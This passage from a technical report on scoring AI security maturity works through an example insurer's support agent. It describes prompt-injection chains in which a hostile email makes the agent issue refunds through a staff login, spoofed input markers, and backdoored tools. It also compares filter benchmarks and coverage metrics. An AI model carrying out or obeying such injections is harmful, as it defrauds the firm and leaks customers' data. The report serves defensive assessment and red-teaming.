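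| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection | The agent reads the email and treats its last line as an instruction | Realized |
| Privilege Escalation | AI Agent Tool Invocation | The agent calls the refund tool through the staff login | Demonstrated |
| Impact | External Harms: Financial Harm | The payment system sends $50 to the stranger's account | Realized |

Every step has been at least demonstrated somewhere, although the labels don't show that anyone has ever completed this exact sequence.

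The chain shows where the insurer can stop the attack. The insurer can't prevent a stranger from writing a prompt at home, and the probing email looks like any other customer's question. Because the insurer invites the public to write in, it can't keep the hostile email out of its mailbox either. A guardrail may catch the injected line, but attackers can rephrase it. The refund call, however, goes through software that the insurer controls and that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the refund tool could pay only the account that the customer's premiums come from, the stranger would get no money even if the email fooled the agent.

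The $50 limit gives only partial protection because an attacker can repeat the last steps with little effort. Two hundred successful emails would cost the insurer $10,000.

The chain also branches, because the same email could instead ask for another policyholder's file, which the agent would find in the document store and quote in its reply. In ATLAS, this is Data from AI Services followed by Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, a technique already rated as realized. Both branches share the steps up to the injection, so an insurer that fixed only the refund tool would still be exposed to the second. The insurer would notice this sooner from the chain than from a table row about refunds.

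### What a chain shows and what a list shows

The insurer's STRIDE list doesn't show the order of events. It puts the email that overrides the agent's instructions and the customer who gains staff powers in separate rows, although they are consecutive steps in one attack. If the steps are written in order as a chain, a team can see that the second depends on the first, and that a control late in the sequence covers earlier failures. A chain is also more useful to people who watch for attacks, because they can see from it what should appear in the logs before the money leaves.

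The list includes two problems that a chain beginning with a stranger's email would miss. An employee could use the shared login to pose as the agent, and the logs can't show who sent a refund. Weak logs could keep the insurer from finding out afterwards what happened, even though they aren't a step in an attack. Drawing the diagram also revealed the staff login. ATLAS warns that agents may have access to tools that their users don't, but an analyst still has to examine the insurer's system to find out that this agent does.

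For these reasons it makes sense to use both. The OpenClaw community's draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* does so by combining ATLAS with data flow diagrams. It covers the agent, its gateway, its links to messaging services and its marketplace for skills.

### Limits of the catalogue

ATLAS depends on what people publish. Researchers publish their demonstrations, and vendors like to publicise attacks that their products would stop, but a firm that has lost money through its own chatbot has reason to keep quiet. Popular products also attract more researchers, as OpenClaw did. Agents built for one company's internal use get little attention, so the lack of a case study on a system like the insurer's would be weak evidence that such systems are safe.

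ATLAS entries differ greatly in breadth. AI Agent Tool Invocation covers an agent that pays a refund, one that runs code and one that opens another application through a link. Special Character Sets covers only an attacker's discovery of the symbols a model uses to separate parts of its input. Financial Harm describes an outcome that could follow from almost any attack. Other entries, such as buying consumer hardware, describe steps that happen outside the victim's control. A firm that uses a count of entries in a score is therefore treating broad and narrow entries as equal.

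ATLAS also describes attacks better than it connects them to defences. The *AI Agent Tool Invocation* page in D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive techniques, repeats the ATLAS description but has no links to defences yet.

ATLAS only thinly covers systems in which several agents work together. It has some relevant entries, such as prompts that copy themselves from one model to another, and a hostile message in a shared chat that affects how an agent treats everyone else there. But most of its agent techniques describe one agent and its tools. Suppose the insurer added a second agent to approve the support agent's refunds. If the support agent took the wrong customer's number from an email and the approving agent assumed that the support agent had checked it, the refund would go through without either agent breaking a rule.

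*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) tried to measure this gap by scoring 16 frameworks, including ATLAS, against 193 threats to systems with several agents. On a three-point scale where the researchers expected an average of at least 2, the frameworks averaged 1.23 on threats that arise because agents behave unpredictably and 1.34 on data leakage. The design made low scores likely. The researchers used generative AI to produce the threats and told it to explain why each one differed from the risks already documented for single models, which most of these frameworks were written to cover. An outside expert reviewed the first list, but a threat generated by a model is weaker evidence than an attack that someone has carried out. The study is still a fair warning that a firm with several cooperating agents could map every ATLAS technique and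 miss threats that arise between the agents.

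## How do threat models feed into a score?

The insurer can use STRIDE and ATLAS to list the threats to its support agent, but neither produces a number. A threat model can affect a score in three ways. An assessor can rate the threat modelling itself, as one domain among several. The people who write a scoring model can use a list of threats to choose which controls the model covers and how much weight each one gets. A firm can also report its coverage, which is the share of known attack techniques for which it has a control.

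The staff login behind the refund tool would count differently on each route. The insurer earns credit for threat modelling because its team found the problem. In a model built from threats to agents, the insurer scores near the bottom for identity because of the same login. The login may barely affect a coverage figure, because the insurer has some control against most of the techniques that exploit it.

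### Threat modelling as a domain

AIMA's threat-assessment practice comes from SAMM. SAMM's criteria are a useful guide to what earns each level in AIMA, although OWASP wrote them for ordinary software and AIMA's wording may differ. According to OWASP SAMM's *Threat Assessment*, a firm at Level 1 makes a best effort to identify the main threats, at Level 2 it standardises the work across the organisation, and at Level 3 it looks for ways to cover more threats. Half of SAMM's practice is risk profiling, in which the firm estimates the likelihood and harm of an attack on each application. The other half is threat modelling.

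The middle column below summarises OWASP SAMM's threat-modelling criteria for each level. The last column lists records that would support a firm's claim to meet them.

| Level | What the firm does | What an assessor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models the threats to high-risk applications when the need arises, uses a simple checklist such as STRIDE, and keeps the results | A list of high-risk applications, with a saved diagram and threat list for each |
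| 2 | Trains staff in one standard method, which includes diagrams, fixes for design flaws and a way to check the result; reviews a threat model when the application or the business changes | The written method, training records, and threat models dated after the last major change |
| 3 | Reviews its threat models regularly, improves the method from experience and automates parts of the work | Dates of yearly reviews, successive versions of the method, and output from the tools |

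Level 1 is deliberately easy to reach. OWASP SAMM recommends starting with a whiteboard or a sheet of paper and avoiding long workshops, so a dated photograph of a whiteboard could be adequate evidence. It also advises teams that add a function to an existing application to examine only that function, which is risky for an agent. Letting the insurer's agent read customers' emails was fairly harmless while it could only answer questions, but became dangerous when the insurer added the refund tool. A team that examined only the new tool might never have reconsidered the agent's access to email.

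STRIDE appears in the guidance for both Level 1 and Level 2, so using it doesn't raise a firm's level. The levels depend mostly on how widely and regularly a firm does threat modelling, and much less on how good any one threat model is. OWASP SAMM suggests evaluating the quality of threat models independently from time to time, but only at Level 3, and it is not one of the criteria assessors check. A firm could therefore have trained staff, a standard method and up-to-date diagrams, and still use a checklist on which prompt injection would be easy to miss. An assessor who has the time should read at least one threat model in full. AIMA's detailed assessment has some room for this because, as SecurityCareers.help notes, assessors also collect data on how each practice performs against its success metrics.

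Another practice mostly covers whether anyone acts on the threats. In OWASP SAMM's architecture assessment, security staff first review an application's design for typical threats, including those from insiders. At the next level, they check how the design handles each threat identified during threat assessment. An assessor who did the same in AIMA's architecture reviews would notice that the insurer hasn't addressed the staff login threat, even though its threat assessment had gone well.

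The insurer's 4 for threat modelling is based on what its team can show for the support agent. The team has a diagram that names the account behind each tool, a STRIDE table with a control beside each threat, and a chain of ATLAS techniques from the hostile email to the refund. It followed the firm's standard method and revised the threat model when the agent gained the refund tool. This earns full credit at Levels 1 and 2. The team has no timetable for later reviews, so it gets only the quarter of the Level 3 credit that SAMM gives for an ad hoc review. The total is 2.25 out of 3. A rough conversion to a scale of 5 gives 3.75, which rounds to 4. The earlier figure for the whole firm, about 1.6 out of 3, was lower because it included systems the team had studied less closely.

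A 4 for threat modelling is reasonable, though some assessors would think it too generous for a team whose most important finding has gone unfixed for months. The insurer's 1 for agent permissions already reflects the login, so lowering both scores would count one weakness twice. It would also make it harder to see that the insurer knows about the problem and hasn't fixed it. OWASP SAMM expects firms to pass threat-modelling results to whoever tracks and repairs defects, and a finding without an owner or a deadline suggests that this did not happen. A missing hand-over is a good reason to refuse a 5, but it would justify a 3 or less only if the team's findings routinely received no follow-up.

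### From a threat to a level

Mapping threats to controls usually starts with a published list. Scoring models use two of OWASP's "Top 10" lists for this. The first covers risks to applications built on language models, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information. OWASP introduced it in 2023 and updated it in 2025, according to the OECD's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*. The second covers AI agents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released it on 10 December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors, and reviewers from bodies such as NIST and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it.

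Neither list has levels, so a firm can't score itself on them, but they influence several documents that firms use for scoring. Cochran (2026), in *SANS AI Security Maturity Model*, says SANS aligned its model with the list for agents. OWASP's *AISVS*, the standard for rating a single AI system, supplies detailed controls for the risks on both lists. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* similarly combines ATLAS with NIST standards to help organisations select and assess controls for systems that contain AI.

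*An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments* (Mok, Jo and Lee, 2026) gives the clearest account of all the steps from threat model to score. Zero trust is the principle that a firm should verify every request, even from users and programs already inside its network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a maturity model for zero trust, with five pillars (identity, devices, networks, applications and data) and four levels (Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal). CISA's model deals mainly with who may access a resource. Mok and colleagues' model, AI-ZTMM, keeps those pillars and levels and adds what an agent does after it gains access.

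They started with the ten categories in OWASP's list for agents, which range from goal hijacking to rogue agents. They then collected controls from 23 academic publications and seven official documents, merged equivalent ones, and dropped any that repeated ordinary IT security. This left 31 requirements, each a control objective that names no product. They turned these into 41 functions, which are the items an assessor rates. Thirty-two functions extend something in CISA's model and nine are new. Eight of the new ones are in the pillars for applications and data.

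Three examples show how a threat becomes something an assessor can look for at the insurer.

| OWASP threat category | Requirement | Function | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Process untrusted external data in isolation | Block prompt injection before it affects the agent's actions | A guardrail on incoming emails |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Give each tool a least-privilege profile | Allow only listed tools, each with the least access it needs | A list of three tools, but no limit on who receives a refund |
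| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Give each agent a unique identity | Register each agent with its own identity, purpose and owner | The staff login |

The assessor then compares these findings with the level descriptions. At Traditional, firms use shared accounts and have no separate way to audit what agents do. At Initial, agents have their own identifiers and the firm keeps lists of approved tools. Advanced adds rules that control actions as they happen, and Optimal extends the controls to an agent's whole lifecycle. The insurer's list of tools fits Initial, but its staff login matches Traditional almost exactly. Mok and colleagues do not combine the results into one score, so the insurer would get a separate level for each pillar, and its Traditional level for identity would remain visible.

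One threat can still carry more weight than another because more items deal with it. Identity and Privilege Abuse leads to ten of the 31 requirements and 15 of the 41 functions, whereas Unexpected Code Execution leads to only three requirements. If a firm turned the levels into numbers and averaged them, more than a third of its score would concern identity abuse. Mok and colleagues think the spread is proportionate to how widely each threat propagates. The spread may also reflect how finely earlier work divided the subject, since a control that the literature describes in four parts can become four requirements. The derivation does not use the frequency or cost of attacks.

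One coder extracted the requirements and assigned them to pillars, so another person might have merged or separated them differently. A panel of 11 security experts reviewed successive versions in six monthly meetings and influenced which requirements the researchers combined, but it took no votes or ratings. Mok and colleagues also checked that every function traces back to a threat and that every threat has a function. An assessor can use these links to explain why an item is in the model. They are little evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers derived every requirement from a threat, and any threat missing from OWASP's list would also be missing from the check.

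### The test against ATLAS

Mok and colleagues tested the model against ATLAS, which they had not used to build it. They kept 38 of the 63 case studies that ATLAS had on 30 June 2026. In these 38, the attacker targeted or abused a language model, another generative model or an agent. They left out cases about image recognition and other older kinds of machine learning. MITRE's records divide the 38 attacks into 326 stages.

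The researchers set aside 81 stages that happen on the attacker's side, such as research and preparation, because the victim's controls can't affect them, and 34 that only describe the result of an earlier action. For each of the remaining 211, two coders independently judged whether CISA's model and AI-ZTMM addressed it. A stage counted as addressed if at least one function dealt directly with the method of attack, and as partially addressed if a function only restricted something the attack depended on. Generic controls that would apply unchanged to unrelated attacks did not count.

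The coders agreed on 89.6% of their judgements about CISA's model and 84.4% of those about AI-ZTMM. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.85 for CISA's model and 0.66 for AI-ZTMM. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion, including those about roughly 33 AI-ZTMM stages, a sizeable number when the main result depends on 95 stages.

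| Assessment | Stages | Addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's model, all stages | 211 | 78 (37.0%) | 7 (3.3%) | 126 (59.7%) |
| AI-ZTMM, stages that CISA's model does not address | 126 | 95 (75.4%) | 5 (4.0%) | 26 (20.6%) |
| Both models together, all stages | 211 | 178 (84.4%) | 7 (3.3%) | 26 (12.3%) |

The percentages seem not to add up. CISA's model leaves 59.7% of the stages unaddressed, which suggests that it covers the other 40.3%. AI-ZTMM covers 75.4% of the gap, or 45.0% of all stages, and 40.3% plus 45.0% is 85.3%, not 84.4%. The difference comes from the seven stages that CISA's model addresses only in part. A simple sum counts all seven as covered and gives 78 + 7 + 95 = 180 stages. The table gives 178, so AI-ZTMM must fully address five of the seven. The other two remain partial, along with the five partial stages from the second row,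 which accounts for the seven in the last row. (The 84.4% agreement between the coders is a coincidence.)

Of the 126 stages that CISA's model does not address, 25 involve prompt injection and 15 involve the misuse of an agent's tools. An insurer that assessed its support agent with CISA's model alone would therefore get little help with prompt injection, the attack it most needs to stop. However, the comparison favors AI-ZTMM because CISA published the current version of its model in 2023 and did not design it to assess autonomous agents. AI-ZTMM also relies on CISA's model for matters such as stolen accounts, so on its own it addresses 136 of the 211 stages, or 64%.

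Of the 26 stages that neither model addresses, 11 are ordinary use of a public AI product or service. Another six consist of watching how an AI model responds, like the stranger's first harmless question to the insurer's agent.

ATLAS was a sensible choice of outside test, although it is less independent than it looks. The literature behind AI-ZTMM dates from January 2025 to June 2026, and several of the attacks in the case studies became public during that period, so some of the researchers who proposed the controls probably had those attacks in mind. Mok and colleagues acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that a stage counts as addressed when the model contains a relevant item, whether or not any firm has implemented the control or the control would work. No organisation had yet applied the model, as Naik and colleagues also noted in October 2026.

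### Coverage as a measure of a firm

A firm can do a similar calculation for itself by counting the techniques for which it has a control. Question 4 of the SANS Institute's questionnaire includes this. A score of 4 requires, among other things, "full kill-chain ATLAS coverage", where a kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack. The question does not specify how many techniques make coverage "full", or whether one control for each tactic would be enough.

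Suppose the insurer's team picks eight ATLAS techniques relevant to the support agent and, as in the AI-ZTMM test, leaves out the attacker's preparation and the final financial loss. The selection and the controls are illustrative.

| ATLAS technique | What it would mean at the insurer | Control | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | A hostile email arrives in the support mailbox | None | No |
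| LLM Prompt Injection | The agent follows an instruction in the email | Guardrail on incoming emails | Yes |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | The attacker disguises the instruction | Guardrail that rejects hidden or encoded text | No |
| Impersonation | A stranger writes in a policyholder's name | Check of the sender against the contact details on file | No |
| Valid Accounts | Someone steals the password to the staff login | Alerts for logins from unfamiliar devices | No |
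| AI Agent Tool Invocation | The email triggers a refund | $50 limit on refunds without approval | Yes |
| Data from AI Services | The agent retrieves another customer's file | None | No |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The agent sends that file to the attacker | Guardrail that blocks replies with another customer's policy number | Yes |

Six of the eight techniques have a control, so coverage is 6 ÷ 8 = 75%. Only three have a control that the insurer has tested, so tested coverage is 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful because an untested guardrail may not be switched on. Reporting only the first would make the insurer look twice as well prepared.

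Neither figure measures how well the controls work. The insurer's testers asked the agent for a $60 refund, which it could not pay without approval, so the $50 limit passed its test. However, the limit does not stop repeated smaller refunds. Under AI-ZTMM's coding rules, it would arguably count as only partial coverage, because it restricts the size of a payment but does not affect how an email triggers one. Full coverage would then fall to five of eight techniques, or 62.5%, with no change to the system.

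Real attacks show the same gap between having a control and stopping an attack. The SesameOp backdoor sent its traffic to a legitimate service, OpenAI's Assistants API. Mok and colleagues point out that a list of approved destinations would not have been enough to block it. A firm with such a list could still claim a control for that technique. They also describe postmark-mcp, a malicious add-on that let AI assistants send email. It behaved normally for 15 versions, then gained one line of code that secretly copied every message to an outside address. Checks on the sender's authenticity did not help because the messages went out through genuine mail servers.

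Coverage also gives every technique the same weight. If the insurer restricted document searches to the customer's own policy, its coverage would rise from 75% to 87.5%. Finding a way to screen out suspicious senders would raise coverage by the same amount, but it would do far less to limit the damage from an email that got through.

### How a firm can inflate its coverage

The easiest way to raise coverage is to shorten the list of techniques. The insurer could argue that nobody can stop strangers from emailing a public address and drop the first technique, which would give six out of seven, or 86%. If it also decided that its document store is not an "AI service", it would reach 100%. Only the first exclusion is defensible, but a reader can't tell that from the percentage alone. Careful researchers also have to decide what to exclude. If Mok and colleagues had counted all 326 stages, the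 same 178 addressed stages would have given 55% instead of 84.4%.

A firm can lengthen the list instead. ATLAS divides prompt injection into three sub-techniques, so the insurer could count each one and credit the same guardrail three times. It would then have controls for eight of ten techniques, or 80%. It could also write a policy telling staff to open only the files they need and count it as a control for Data from AI Services, although that policy wouldn't restrict the agent. Or it could keep using an old edition of ATLAS, which has fewer techniques for agents.

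The scale can distort the result too. In their comparison of 16 frameworks, Nguyen and colleagues ranked the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative first with 65.3% coverage. They also concluded that no framework achieves majority coverage of any threat category, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. One possible explanation is that the percentage is a share of the maximum score on a scale from 1 to 3. If so, 65.3% is an average of 1.96, just below the 2 that they treat as the minimum, and a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%.

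A buyer who receives a coverage figure should therefore ask for the list behind it, including the edition of ATLAS, the techniques the firm left out and its reasons. The firm should decide what counts as a control before it starts counting, and have a second person judge each technique separately, as the two coders did for AI-ZTMM. It also helps to follow each attack from beginning to end and ask which tested control would stop it. In the insurer's refund attack, only the guardrail on incoming emails would.

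## How are input and output controls scored?

The insurer scores 4 for input and output controls. Its guardrail on incoming emails justifies that score only if someone has measured how many attacks it catches and how many genuine emails it delays.

### Controls along the path of an email

Input controls act on text before the model follows it, and output controls act on what the model produces. The insurer can place controls at five points between the mailbox and the log.

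| Point in the path | Control | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| An email arrives | Input filter | A guardrail that looks for text addressed to the agent |
| Software assembles the model's input | Separation of the insurer's instructions from untrusted text | Markers around each email |
| The agent searches the document store | Limits on retrieval | None |
| The model writes a reply or a tool request | Output check before anyone shows, stores or executes the result | A guardrail that blocks replies with another customer's policy number; the $50 limit |
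| Any control steps in | Log of the violation | A record of each flagged email and blocked reply |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* cover several of these controls, which belong to the AI Controls Matrix, the catalogue that AISMM's objectives refer to. Under control AIS-09, a firm should "validate, filter, modify or block" hostile input, so a filter need not reject it outright. The insurer could delete the suspicious sentence, send the email to a clerk, or let the agent answer it with the refund tool switched off.

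Control AIS-15 covers separating instructions from data. The insurer keeps its instructions on its own server, puts markers around the customer's email, and tells the model to treat everything between the markers as information. An attacker could type a closing marker in the email, so that the rest appears to come from the insurer. The software must remove any markers from the email first, and the Alliance tells auditors to test whether it does. Markers lower the risk but don't remove it, because the model still reads the instructions and the email together. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz added markers and stripped markup in their chatbot test, and 15% of attacks still succeeded.

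A retrieval limit applies the customer's permissions to the agent's search, so a question about one policy cannot bring up another customer's file. Retrieved documents can also contain planted instructions. *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), recommends treating every model input as untrusted and cleaning retrieved text.

Output checks have to cover the text an agent saves and the tool requests it makes, as well as its replies. A summary saved to a customer's file could carry an attacker's instruction to the next program that reads it. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists a control that checks the details of each tool request and limits the order in which an agent may use its tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in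 which contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In an attack like this, a guardrail that checked only the insurer's replies would pass a polite answer about cover while the refund went through.

Logs are useful even when the filter works. If one sender's emails trigger it ten times in an hour and the eleventh passes, the log gives staff a reason to read that email.

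### What each level requires

The SANS Institute scores input and output controls in question 5, together with the rest of secure development. The first two columns below summarise its descriptions, and the third gives examples of how they might apply to the insurer.

| Score | SANS description | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The firm builds AI without its security staff | A developer connects the agent to the mailbox with no filter |
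| 2 | Projects consult security staff now and then | Someone suggests a filter, and one team switches it on |
| 3 | Architecture standards exist, and security is part of the whole lifecycle | A written rule requires a filter and an output check for every agent that reads outside text |
| 4 | Real-time detection of prompt injection and guardrails on agents' calls, with secure pipelines and records of model versions | The filter screens each email before the agent acts, and software checks each refund request |
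| 5 | Defences adapt and improve themselves, and deliberate faults test resilience continuously | Staff switch off the filter in a test copy to see whether the other controls hold |

AISMM spreads the same controls over several categories. Application Security (APP) covers guardrails, input and output checks, hardening of the agent's standing instructions, and human approval. Data Security (DAT) covers retrieval that respects permissions, and Security Monitoring (MON) covers the logs. The Cloud Security Alliance names AISMM's five levels Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. The insurer could score well in APP but badly in DAT because its document store has no retrieval limit. Question 5 of the SANS questionnaire would not show that difference.

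Under the Alliance's auditing guidelines, auditors should verify that a firm regularly reviews how effective its input validation is and has metrics for unsafe outputs. The SANS description does not require this, although SANS does require measurement for a 4 on several other questions, including the accuracy of a firm's own AI-based threat detection. A firm could therefore claim a 4 for guardrails with a real-time filter that catches almost nothing. An assessor should ask for the filter's measured results before giving a 4, even though question 5 does not require them.

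### Measuring a filter

The simplest filters look for known phrases. Most newer ones are small models that estimate the probability that text is an attack, and the firm sets a threshold above which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks and flags more harmless text. Anthropic says it widened the "safety margin" for the classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5 for misuse, accepting that they would block more harmless requests.

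Three rates describe the result:

- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.
- The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, such as a refund.

The attack success rate depends on the whole system. If a filter misses 5% of hostile emails and the model follows the instructions in one in five of those, 1% of the attacks succeed.

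Because nearly all emails are harmless, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose the insurer receives 100,000 emails, of which 100 are hostile, and its filter has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The filter stops 95 attacks and misses 5, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless emails. Only 8.7% of the 1,094 flagged emails are real attacks.

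If *h* is the share of inputs that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flagged inputs that are hostile is *d* × *h* ÷ (*d* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)). The table applies this formula to the insurer's 100,000 emails.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless emails flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
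| 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

Catching four more attacks barely changes the share of flags that are real attacks, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to about half. *PromptShield* (2025), which presents a filter for prompt injection, also concludes that a low false-positive rate matters more than a high detection rate because attacks are so rare. This rule is sound for a filter that would otherwise overwhelm staff with false alarms, but in the last row, 30 hostile emails reach the agent.

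If a clerk needs two minutes for each flagged email, the filter in the first row creates about 36 hours of work. Clerks who find eleven harmless emails for every attack may also start to approve flagged emails without reading them closely.

### What recent tests found

Filters that seem similar perform very differently. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them on the output of an agent's tools, such as emails, records and confirmations. To get outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task in two benchmarks of simulated agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model. Liu then planted attacks and labeled any output that changed as hostile. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and code.

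The table gives results for six of the filters. The first two columns of figures use each filter's default threshold. The other three use a threshold that limits false positives to 1%.

| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
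| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen filters on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo at the same false-positive rate. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It had also seen most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and in τ-bench it caught them no more often than unfamiliar ones. Liu concludes that a filter works on text that resembles its training data in form. An insurer that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA result might therefore have bought little protection.

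Routine text triggered the false alarms. For example, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. A false alarm on any one tool output blocks the whole task, and AgentDojo's tasks average about 3.5 outputs. A filter that flags 30% of outputs would therefore block about 71% of tasks if its errors were independent. ProtectAI v2 blocked 69.1% of tasks.

Liu's detection figures are somewhat inflated because the 1% threshold was set using the same harmless data as the test. The data were also simulated. The filters' tendency to raise false alarms was fairly consistent across the two agent benchmarks, so that finding is safer to generalise.

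Detectors can also flag harmless text that resembles an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors on several kinds of difficult input. One scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are real, but it still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves reached an F1 of 0.95 at any threshold while flagging 10% or fewer of those prompts. They chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so detectors should flag less harmless text in an ordinary mailbox. But an insurance customer may well write "please ignore my previous email", and Shire and Kim's simplest detector flagged 25% of harmless legal text.

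The same arithmetic applies to vendors' own comparisons. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, compared their company's product with guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. Their product came first, with a detection rate of 96.5%, and it correctly passed 90.4% of harmless inputs. Wrongly flagging the other 9.6% would mean flagging about 9,600 of the insurer's genuine emails, and only about one flag in a hundred would be a real attack. The test also included requests for hateful or violent content, so the figures do not measure prompt injection alone.

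*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that phrase-matching filters catch at most 35–45% of subtle injections hidden in other content. Large models make better filters but still raise false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested detection on web pages, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the leading models, at 3.8% to 4.8%.

*BrowseSafe++* also found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model flagged the attack when asked only to detect attacks. A separate check before the agent acts can therefore catch planted instructions that the agent would otherwise follow.

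### How much the model matters

Some models resist prompt injection far better than others, with or without a filter. In the competition mentioned above, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By July 2026, single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a benchmark of indirect injection, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT 5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

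An insurer might improve security more by moving its agent from a weak model to a strong one than by adding a second filter. Question 5 gives no credit for changing the model. AISMM gives credit indirectly, because its Model Security category includes the choice of model.

An attack success rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. VentureBeat compared figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

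### Should a filter alone earn a high level?

The first objection is that attackers can keep trying. If a filter misses 5% of hostile emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 different emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers can do better by learning from failures and changing their approach. Most published tests use fixed sets of attacks, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. Liu also cites earlier research in which defences that had done well on fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted.

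A filter's result also depends on how a text looks, which the attacker controls, whereas a limit on which account can receive a refund applies however the email is worded. Liu therefore recommends combining filters with defences that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions.

Filters still remove most of the crude, repeated attacks. In the insurer's example, 95 of 100 hostile emails never reach the agent, and each blocked attempt leaves a record. The Opus 4.6 figures show a smaller gain against a persistent attacker. Filters are also quick to install, since the firm doesn't have to change the agent.

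Both arguments are compatible with giving filters partial credit. A reasonable rule would give a firm with an unmeasured filter at most a 2 or 3, and reserve 4 for a firm that has measured its filter on its own traffic and checks what the agent does. Scoring the filter separately from agent permissions is important because even an excellent filter doesn't reduce the damage from an email it misses.

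### What supports the insurer's 4

Suppose the insurer's team ran its filter on 5,000 old customer emails and 200 hostile emails that the team wrote for the test. The filter flagged 40 of the customer emails (0.8%) and 176 of the hostile ones (88%). The team recorded the threshold, repeats the test after each change to the agent, and reviews the log of flagged emails every week. Software blocks replies that contain another customer's policy number and holds any refund above $50 for approval. With these documents, a score of 4 is defensible.

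The insurer scores below 5 because nobody has tested its guardrail against hidden or encoded text and its defences do not adapt without staff intervention. The missing retrieval limit could also justify a 3, but the assessor had already counted it under agent permissions.

Several attacks could still succeed despite the score of 4. At the measured rate, 12 of every 100 hostile emails reach an agent that uses the staff login. The filter looks for hidden instructions, so it would miss a customer's lie about a double charge. The output check looks for policy numbers, so it would pass a reply that quoted another customer's medical history without the number.

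The filter's confidence can also mislead the insurer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies cases in which a detector gives a real attack a very low probability, and the rest of the system treats that as proof of safety. The insurer would create this problem if it raised the $50 limit for emails that the filter rated as harmless. An attacker who got past the filter would then also get a larger refund.

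## How is red-teaming scored, and how often is enough?

The insurer measured its filter by counting the hostile emails it flagged. A red-team exercise tests the whole agent, so the result depends on whether the attacker gets a refund or another customer's file. The insurer scores 3 for red-teaming.

### How an exercise works

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* describes a process in which testers agree on goals and scope, study the system, use a threat model to identify likely attacks, and write scenarios. They then run the attacks, judge how harmful the successful ones are, and repeat them after the firm fixes the weaknesses.

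For prompt injection, testers start with a collection of known attacks, set aside any that the firm would tolerate if they succeeded, and adapt the rest to the system. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, whose attack success rate can be misleading if the test prompts are unrelated to banking. The insurer's testers should likewise write emails about claims, premiums and refunds.

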